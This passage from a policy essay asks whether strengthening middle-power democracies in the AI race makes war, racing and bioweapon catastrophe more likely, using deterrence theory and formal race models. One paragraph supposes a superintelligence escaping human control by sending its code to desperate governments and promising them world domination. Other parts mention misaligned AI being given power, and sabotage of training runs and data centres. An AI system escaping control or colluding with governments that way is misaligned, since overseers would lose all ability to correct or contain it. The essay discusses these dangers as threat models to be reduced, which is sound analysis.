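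Europe's earlier history supports the same conclusion. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), describes the nineteenth century as extraordinarily peaceful. The eighteenth century was much more violent, yet Europe had several great powers in both, so something other than their number must explain the difference.

There are too few cases to settle the question. The modern world has had one long period with two superpowers, and both had nuclear weapons for most of it, so nobody can separate the effect of the weapons from the effect of having two powers. It has had only one period with a single superpower. Singer and his colleagues had about 30 five-year intervals, and these weren't independent, since the Second World War grew partly out of the First. Classifying just those two wars differently could reverse a result about the size of wars.

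### Peace between democracies

Established democracies have hardly ever fought wars against each other. In *Domestic Politics and War* (1988), Jack Levy described this as about the nearest thing to an empirical law in international relations. If the pattern continued, it would be very good news for a world of strong middle-power democracies. One explanation, dating back to Immanuel Kant, is that citizens who must pay for a war and fight in it are reluctant to start one. Democracies may also expect each other to compromise, and their public debates make a surprise attack difficult.

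Critics have questioned both the finding and the explanations. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa (1995), in *Polities and Peace*, found no clear difference before 1914 and attributed the later peace to the common interests that the Cold War gave most democracies. Sebastian Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, argued that respect between democracies can't be a strong restraint, because the United States helped to overthrow elected governments during the Cold War, as in Guatemala in 1954. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden common cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain away the correlation between democracy and peace. The correlation is therefore probably not an accident, but this doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

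It matters which explanation is right, because AI could weaken some restraints but not others. If robots did the fighting and AI made the country rich enough to pay for them, voters would have less reason to object to a war. A strong democracy may also coerce a weak one without fighting. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to the presidency, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark. Denmark would be easier to threaten if it also depended on American AI. The finding also doesn't cover the six pairs that include China, or a democracy that turns into a dictatorship after its friends have helped to arm it.

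### Fighting before it is too late

War kills people and destroys wealth, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that both sides would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why reasonable governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power can't easily convince others that it will keep its promises.

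Suppose a leading state and its rival have 10 units of wealth to divide this year and 100 in all later years. The winner of a war takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. The rival has a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance once the leader has superintelligence. If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 110 − 10 = 45. If it waits, the leader can later give it nothing, because a war would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the rival. Even if the leader hands over all 10 units this year, the rival does better by fighting now.

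Both the leader and the rival would gain if the leader promised the rival 50 of the later 100 units and kept that promise. The rival would get 50 and the leader 60, while a war now is worth 45 to each. But the leader would have no reason to keep the promise once it had superintelligence.

The same calculation shows how strengthening a middle power could either cause a war or prevent one:

| The middle power's strength | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
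|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 10% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Strong now, weak later | 50% | 10% | 45 | 10 |
| Strong throughout | 50% | 50% | 45 | 50 |

A middle power that stays weak accepts domination because it can't resist, while one that stays strong keeps the peace on much better terms. The danger comes from a country that could do great damage today but expects to be helpless in a few years, because it has a reason to attack while it still can. Destroying the leading AI power's data centres might be enough to win, without any conquest. So it would be risky to give middle powers better missiles and hackers without also securing them a lasting share of AI or another durable source of power.

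Becoming stronger can also provoke an attack. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it expected Iraq to become more dangerous later. A democratic coalition that announced a frontier AI project would give China and Russia a similar reason to sabotage it before it was ready. Regional rivals might react as well. Leicht warns that the uneven spread of new strategic technologies has often triggered dormant conflicts, because some states want to use a temporary advantage and others fear that their chance is passing. If South Korea received much better military AI than North Korea, both motives could arise on the same border.

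AI may also make it harder for governments to judge who would win a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might not know that hackers had compromised its systems. Two governments could then both expect to win the same war. This supports Waltz's worry about miscalculation, since each additional power would have to estimate the strength of all the others.

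### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of an early attack could keep the peace. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. In this theory, if one state tries to build a superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project, because they must fear both that the state will dominate them and that it will lose control of the AI. A state that expects this response will not try to build one.

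The rivals would begin with spying. They might then secretly corrupt a model's training or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent all this. Burying a data centre might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

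They don't expect the arrangement to stay safe without precautions. They say states should tell one another how they would respond to particular actions, and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections should let rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, such as customer support, so that they don't bomb the ordinary service by mistake.

Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about superpowers, but say that a project can expect sabotage if *any* capable rival considers it an unacceptable risk. A larger number of capable rivals would therefore make sabotage more likely, both for dangerous projects and for harmless ones attacked by mistake. Suppose each rival has a 60% chance of attacking a project that threatens it, and a 2% chance of attacking a harmless one by mistake. With five independent rivals, the chance that at least one attacks rises to 99% for the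 dangerous project and almost 10% for the harmless one.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that the threat of attack would work even between the United States and China. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. China might not attack because it feared retaliation or hoped to catch up by stealing the finished model. The United States could also enlarge its projects so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

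Delaney adds that because Russia can't compete in AI by other means, it may have more reason than China to attack. The same would be true of a middle power with no frontier developer and no access to anyone else's models. Britain or Japan would have less to gain from sabotage if it shared in the benefits of the American project and trusted that its share would last. Guaranteed access therefore helps prevent war as well as benefiting the country that receives it.

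In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash conclude that uncertainty about what a rival's AI might do could make an early attack very tempting. But leaders may also hesitate to risk a great war over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

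Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma in the RAND findings. War becomes more likely if leaders believe in very powerful AI, so telling them about it could be dangerous, but leaving them ignorant seems crazy. Davidson's plan faces this problem because he wants middle powers to take superintelligence seriously. Explaining what AI might do would probably be safer if leaders were also shown a realistic way to remain secure, since those who see only the danger are the most likely to act desperately.

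Other strategists would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. Middle powers could use the same approach, for example by building power grids that hackers can't shut down, which would make them harder to coerce without giving their neighbours a new reason to fear them.

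### Kill switches on American data centres

Davidson suggests a more direct solution to the commitment problem, which is to give allies a way to destroy American data centres if they lose access to AI. These kill switches would enforce a deal in which allies traded chips for frontier AI. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

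If the switches worked, they would give allies some power over the United States even after it had pulled far ahead. In the numerical example, the middle power's later chance of success would no longer fall to 10%, so it would have less reason to fight early. The United States would also benefit, because allies would believe its promise to share AI and could keep supplying chips without fearing that the chips would help it dominate them later.

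The cut-off of June 2026 was the kind of event that the switches are meant to punish. If Britain had responded by destroying the data centres, it would have started a conflict with its main ally over an order that Washington lifted within three weeks. It would also have lost the American models still available to it and helped China take the lead. A threat this harmful to the country making it would be hard to believe, except perhaps if that country already expected to lose its independence.

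The switches would also be least reliable when allies needed them most. A government with superintelligence might find a way to disable them, or secretly copy its models to a data centre without them. Allies who suspected this would have to decide whether to use the switches while they still worked. The switches would be an obvious target for hackers too, since anyone who gained control of them could cripple American AI and let an ally take the blame.

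A better design would suspend the computers temporarily instead of destroying them, and would require several governments to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches among the ways to make deterrence more stable. With the same 60% and 2% figures, requiring three of five allies to act would cut the chance of a mistaken shutdown from almost 10% to less than 0.01%. The chance of responding to a real betrayal would fall from 99% to 68%. The risk of a mistaken shutdown would be higher if the allies shared faulty intelligence, but a temporary shutdown would leave time to correct a mistake. The hardest part would be getting the United States to agree, since it would have to accept this weakness while competing with China.

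### Nuclear retaliation

Davidson also advises middle powers to keep any second-strike force they have, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack and hit back. He doesn't want the weapons used, but thinks having them would make invasion too dangerous to attempt and strengthen a country's position when it demanded a superintelligence that respected its sovereignty. Among the middle-power democracies, this advice applies mainly to Britain and France.

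A nuclear force deters only actions that its owner would plausibly risk destruction to prevent. No British prime minister would start a nuclear war over access to an AI model, or because the American economy had grown too large. Britain's weapons also give it little leverage against the United States, because its submarines carry American-made missiles that come from a shared stock and go back to Georgia for maintenance. France, which builds its own missiles, is in a stronger position.

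AI might also make these forces easier to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine systems that could find submarines underwater, track mobile launchers or shoot down nearly every missile. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, say the stakes of the AI race depend largely on whether AI could give a state such abilities. Fearon is more confident in deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, his chapter in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Delaney also expects an attempt to disable a large arsenal to miss some weapons, perhaps dozens. But Britain may have only one armed submarine at sea at a time, so an attacker would have much less to find.

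Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if the attack was impossible. A government that thought its weapons might not survive would want to launch them quickly in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. France or Britain could be in that position during an intelligence explosion. Keeping more submarines at sea and people in charge of any launch would be safer than trying to react faster.

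In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether more countries should have nuclear weapons. Waltz argued that more might be better, because with even a small nuclear force a country can threaten attackers with obvious and unbearable damage, which makes governments cautious. Sagan replied that military organisations, not perfectly rational governments, look after the weapons. Officers may favour preventive war, fail to protect their forces from attack, or follow routines that cause accidents. Strong civilian control reduces some of these dangers but doesn't prevent accidents.

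India and Pakistan offer some support for both Waltz and Sagan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. The new weapons did not prevent the war, but the fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would expect. Pakistan's army had planned the operation with little civilian oversight, which fits Sagan's account.

Britain and France have had nuclear weapons since 1952 and 1960, so keeping them would not suddenly shift the balance of power. Building them would be much riskier for South Korea or Japan, even though both are stable democracies with good reasons to feel threatened. South Korea would be in the most danger while it was still building its arsenal, because North Korea would have a reason to attack and South Korea could not yet retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

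## Do more competitors mean a more dangerous race?

A country can also endanger everyone by building advanced AI carelessly because it fears coming second. Davidson, writing for Forethought, lists more intense racing among the downsides of strengthening middle powers, since they might join in. In most mathematical models of such races, extra competitors increase the danger. But the models usually assume that every competitor has a fair chance of winning, which is not true of most middle powers.

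### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the basic model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

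Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is 4, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is four times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

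In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it expects to do one time in *n*. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, these two effects balance:

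$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%. With more teams, each expects to win less often, so it worries less about the consequences of its own carelessness, but it still gains as much speed by reducing safety.

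The number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*) affect the risk only through their product, *en*. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 therefore run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make the race more dangerous if the teams also mind losing to one another much less.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

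| What each team knows | Two teams (*µ* = 1, *e* = 1) | Five teams (*µ* = 1, *e* = 1) | Two teams (*µ* = 4, *e* = 0.5) | Five teams (*µ* = 4, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

In the model, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and can see a rival close behind. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.25 gives a 75% risk.

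Extra teams never make the race safer when teams know either nobody's capability or everybody's. They can make it safer when each team knows only its own and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *µ* is above about 3.8. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. This exception probably doesn't apply to AI today. Companies publish test results and can try out each other's products, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table.

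### Estimates for two to five companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies in more detail. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would ruin all the companies, but each considers only its own loss.

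| Who decides the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% for three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The differences between the rows are more informative. One more month of delay reduces the danger for everybody, and under a common rule a small reduction would be enough to justify the month. Three competing companies would each need a reduction 33 times as large before slowing down.

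Gan assumes that each added company brings its own full supply of chips. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume instead that companies divide a fixed pool of resources. They still find that as the number of companies grows, the companies put more of the pool into speed and less into safety. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

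In these models, more companies therefore mean more danger whether a newcomer brings new chips or takes them from others. But all the companies in the models are equally strong. A French company with a small fraction of OpenAI's computing power would be a very different addition from a fourth company as strong as OpenAI.

### When states would rather stop

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, no team can stop, and when enmity is total, no outcome is worse for a team than a rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) change both assumptions. They imagine two states that can each either race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. Based on surveys of experts, they assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and they assume no chance of one if a pausing state wins.

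A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, so *W* measures how much better it is to win than to lose. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be greater than 1. A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{0.15}{\sigma}\right)\right)P_{lose} - 1$$

Here *P*<sub>lose</sub> is its chance of losing if both do the same thing, and *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, even a slight advantage usually decides the race.

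With two equal states, *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, both states race if losing control of a superintelligence would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above that threshold, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If *W* falls to 0.7, the first threshold falls to 0.8, so states pause more readily when losing the race is less terrible.

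A large lead creates a different problem. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states raced or both paused, it would always match a pause by its rival, but the state behind would match the leader's pause only if *C* were above about 3.6. With *C* at 2, the leader would pause while the other state raced to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues model only two states but expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. Their formula supports this if it also holds for *n* equal states, each with a 1 − 1/*n* chance of losing. The threshold for a joint pause would then rise from 1.6 with two states to 2.5 with three and 3.1 with five, but would never exceed 4.2. Adding a third equal competitor would therefore reduce the room for a moratorium more than adding a tenth competitor would.

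A much weaker state would make less difference. If it had a 1% chance of winning, it could raise that chance to about 4% by racing while everyone else paused. The added risk of catastrophe would be about 0.65%. But the states in this model choose only once, whereas a weak state with enough chips could catch up during a ten-year pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite warnings from researchers, the international AI safety summits and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a president would weigh an uncertain catastrophe against a lead over China.

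### The least cautious state

Information about rivals has the opposite effect when competitors are able to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe one another well, each waits for the others to give up first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two equally advanced companies that both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. Openness can therefore make a race both more dangerous and easier to end. With more competitors, each company has more rivals to watch.

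Rendall and colleagues describe, without a formal model, a danger that grows with the number of developers. Even responsible governments will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide for everybody. If each state independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would make this mistake would be about 10% with two states and 30% with seven.

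The same is true of useful discoveries. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learned how to align one would have good reason to tell the others. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. More countries working on alignment would make such a discovery more likely, and Canada or Britain could do this work without trying to build the most capable model. Their researchers would need good access to the leading models, though, because results from weaker models might not apply to stronger ones.

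### Customers, suppliers and builders

A middle power that only buys access to AI adds no competitor, but its payments can still affect the race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. UChicago Harris adds that the extra resources may also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they can then afford to spend more on safety. If business from middle powers kept a third American company at the frontier, those countries would pay lower prices, but everyone would face a more dangerous race.

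A chip supplier doesn't add a competitor either, but it can change how far apart the existing competitors are. When capabilities are public, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. If middle powers carried out Davidson's threat to supply China, both superpowers would have more reason to cut corners on safety. Keeping the lead wide would have the opposite effect, although it might make China more desperate. A supplier that limited everyone's chips equally could slow the race without changing who was ahead.

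A coalition would be a new competitor only if it trained its own frontier model. Even then, the leader's precautions would depend on its lead over the second-place developer, so a coalition in third place wouldn't affect them until it moved into second. Leicht's pooled project would need about two years to reach the frontier even if everything went well. During an intelligence explosion, a coalition that far behind would probably never matter to the leaders. It could matter if progress were slow, or if the United States and China had paused and given it time to catch up. If they had paused, the coalition could ruin an otherwise working agreement.

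Britain might have a faster way to join the race. A reader of Davidson's essay for Forethought pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is still a company registered in Britain, and suggested that the government could take it over as a last resort. Britain would then have some of the world's best AI researchers, if they chose to stay, but Google would keep most of the data centres they depend on. The United States would also have strong reasons to retaliate.

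Following Davidson's advice not to build frontier models would keep the number of competitors down. If several countries ignored it, a joint project would be safer than separate national ones. Armstrong and colleagues also think merging teams is the most helpful way to reduce their number.

### Could a careful newcomer slow the others?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes make a race safer. If a developer can convince its rivals that it will put safety ahead of speed, they have less reason to hurry. A European project with strict legal limits might be more convincing than a private company, because its managers could not drop the limits when investors complained.

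Gan is less hopeful. When companies are equally strong and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize for winning is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company would be worth without it, where *N* is the number of companies. This is always true with two companies, but the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much with three companies and more than 15 times as much with five. Below that level, the others speed up if they can. A cautious company is therefore most likely to slow its rivals when it has few of them.

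A middle-power project could influence the leaders of the race only if it came close to the frontier, and voters who had paid hundreds of billions for it might not accept deliberately slow progress. Governments could instead put the same legal limits on the models they buy from American companies, which would reward caution without adding a competitor.

### Handing decisions to AI

Competition could also push governments and companies to let AI make decisions before anyone can check how it makes them. A general who waits for human approval may lose to one who lets AI choose targets in seconds, and a company run by people may lose customers to one run by AI. Forethought's list of costs includes this danger, and Davidson worries in particular that states might race to hand power to misaligned AI.

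For example, letting AI make military decisions might give a state an advantage worth 3 points over rivals that keep people in charge, but add a risk that leaves every state, including itself, 1 point worse off. A state that switched alone would gain 2 points. If every state switched, none would have the advantage and each would bear the risks added by all of them. Compared with keeping people in charge everywhere, each state would be 2 points worse off if there were two states and 7 points worse off if there were seven.

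However, the seven states would put this pressure on one another only if they were rivals. Canada doesn't need to make military decisions faster than Britain, and neither is likely to automate its army out of fear of the other. Both might do so out of fear of Russia, but Russia would be a threat even if Canada and Britain were weak. Commercial competition is harder to avoid, because even friendly countries compete for the same customers. If a single state were dominant, governments would not put this pressure on one another, but companies, generals and politicians within that state still could.

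Rendall and colleagues explain why the mistakes could be serious. AI may overlook things that people understand intuitively, and an adversary may be able to manipulate it. Officials who don't recognise these weaknesses might rely too much on its judgement in a crisis. Even if AI does exactly what each government wants, governments that seek power above all may gain influence at the expense of those that don't.

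Davidson's plan for a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries could add to this pressure. Middle powers would have to demand it early, when researchers would have had the least time to find out whether the AI was safe to put in charge.

Allied democracies could reduce the pressure by agreeing on which decisions people must continue to make, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons or arrest citizens. They would also need enough trained officials to make those decisions without AI. Otherwise human approval would become a formality, since nobody would know enough to refuse.

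### Waking up more governments

Davidson accepts that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner. Alarmed governments might pay for data centres, buy more AI and fund their own AI companies.

The direct effect is probably small. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, adding 10% to it would mean reaching any given amount of computing power only about a month sooner. Even that assumes chipmakers could produce the extra chips. If they were already making as many as they could, most of the chips Europe bought would otherwise have gone to American companies.

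The political effect could be greater. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that the story of a race between superpowers comes mainly from the United States. If Europe and Japan joined in, Chinese leaders might decide they had to race too. But the American president already says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so American and Chinese leaders seem unlikely to learn much from the Canadian government's concern about AI.

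What governments learn about superintelligence also matters. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states have more reason to race if they come to value winning more, and more reason to stop if they come to think losing control would be worse. A campaign focused only on power could raise *W* from 0.7 to 1, in which case a catastrophe would have to be twice as bad for equal rivals to pause. The September 2026 Call for Control shows that fear of losing control can also lead governments to ask for oversight. Advocates who want middle powers to take superintelligence seriously should therefore explain both what it could do for its owner and why it might not obey them.

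### Countries without guarantees

Leaving middle powers weak might not keep them out of the race. A country that expects to lose everything if someone else builds superintelligence first has a strong reason to take risks, and a secure share would weaken that reason. With *W* at 1, the state with a 12% chance of winning joined the leader's pause only if *C* was above 3.6. If a guarantee let it keep 70% of the value of winning even when it lost, *W* would be 0.3 and the threshold for *C* would fall to about 0.4.

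*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind makes competitors develop AI less safely. An idealised experiment is weak evidence about governments, which have advisers, parliaments and much more to lose, but the result supports the idea that a competitor's position in the race affects how careful it is.

Desperate countries might also accept help from a superintelligence trying to escape human control. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that such a system could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that already had good AI and a secure place in the world would find it easier to refuse.

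But a country without access to AI usually has few chips too, so it may be eager to race but unable to. Access could also help a country race, because good AI models can write code and do research for a new frontier project. Suppliers could forbid customers to use the models for frontier training, and middle powers could accept that condition in return for a reliable guarantee of access. That guarantee would have to be more reliable than the access they lost in June 2026.

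## Are bioweapons and similar technologies harder to control among many powers?

Reliable access to frontier AI might make a country less likely to race, but it would also give better tools to everyone there, including anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. In the list of drawbacks he wrote for Forethought, Davidson gives one line to the difficulty of controlling offence-dominant technologies such as bioweapons, which make attacking much cheaper or easier than defending. A small team might be able to release a dangerous virus, while stopping it could require vaccines for most of the world. Davidson doesn't say why the number of powers would matter, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered a reason.

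### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one, but they turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If people could have made an atomic bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, no government could have kept the method secret for long, and fanatics and extortionists would have destroyed many cities.

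The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

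- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something illegal.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

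A weapon can threaten civilisation even if it isn't very easy to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

He doubts that changing people's motives would help much. Halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, since the other half would remain. His more general solution is for every state to police its own territory extremely well, and for some form of global governance to ensure that they all do.

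This argument is awkward for middle-power democracies. Bostrom says a state might refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy, and that other states could then fairly complain, even if it was otherwise well governed. Germany might be such a state, and it would find it harder to refuse if it were weak. In 2010 its constitutional court struck down a law that made phone companies store records of everybody's calls, which is very mild compared with the surveillance Bostrom has in mind.

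Bostrom accepts that one superpower that could impose protective measures on everyone in an emergency would be enough to deal with this danger. But he doesn't conclude that the world should have such a power, and he shares the worry that a bad world government might last indefinitely.

### Two powers or ten

Suppose that *N* powers each have a chance *r* of letting a catastrophe through in any year. Over *T* years, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

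$$P = 1 - (1-r)^{NT}$$

If *r* is 1%, the risk over twenty years is 33% with two powers and 87% with ten. Ten powers would be as safe as two only if each cut its yearly rate to about 0.2%. Having more democracies may insure against political failure, since it may be enough for one to survive, but it adds to this risk because a single power's failure is enough to harm everyone.

The calculation assumes that every power adds the same risk, regardless of the power's size. That makes little sense if the danger comes from people and laboratories. If ten powers replaced two and divided the world's laboratories equally, each would have a fifth as many as each of the two had. Each would then add a fifth of the risk, or 0.2% a year, and the total would stay at 33%. Canada's universities also exist whether or not Canada is powerful, so strengthening Canada raises the risk only if it leads to dangerous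 work that nobody would otherwise do, or lets Canada reject safeguards that others would have imposed.

Some governments are also much more careful than others. Suppose nine powers each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a tenth has a yearly risk of 5%. The combined risk over twenty years is 70%. Removing the nine careful powers would only reduce it to 64%, while lowering the careless power's yearly risk to 1% would reduce it to 32%.

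The results also change if the failures are connected or the yearly rate changes:

| Assumption | Two powers | Ten powers |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% yearly risk | 33% | 87% |
| Each has a 1% yearly risk, but all fail together | 18% | 18% |
| Independent risks start at 1% and halve every five years | 14% | 52% |
| Independent risks start at 1% and double every five years | 88% | Over 99% |

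If all the powers relied on the same faulty system for spotting suspicious orders of DNA, they might fail together, in which case extra powers would add no risk. The last row is more worrying because even a world with only two powers will probably suffer a catastrophe within twenty years if attacking keeps getting easier and nobody improves the defences. Having fewer powers would delay the catastrophe but not prevent it.

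### When well-meaning people disagree

Someone who means well could also start a catastrophe, just as the least cautious government in an AI race may decide for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take a risky step alone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it.

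Suppose the step's true value is below zero by the size of a typical error (one standard deviation). Each member then has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one member takes it is 29% with two members, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

Something like this may have happened in Canada. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta published an account of how they had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. They hoped the work would lead to a better vaccine, but critics feared it would help somebody recreate smallpox. Two journals rejected the paper before a third accepted it. Canada's power in the world didn't matter, because publication needed only one team and one journal. People at laboratories, journals and companies make most of these decisions. States matter because they can overrule them, and a researcher whose work is banned in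 one independent state may be able to move to another.

Talking before acting would help, though some facts may be too dangerous to share. People can also be more cautious if they know that others face the same choice. In one version of the model, where the true value of acting and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

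Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem can occur in reverse when everyone must agree. The most pessimistic member can then block something useful, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Deciding by majority would therefore be safer than letting each power act alone or block the others.

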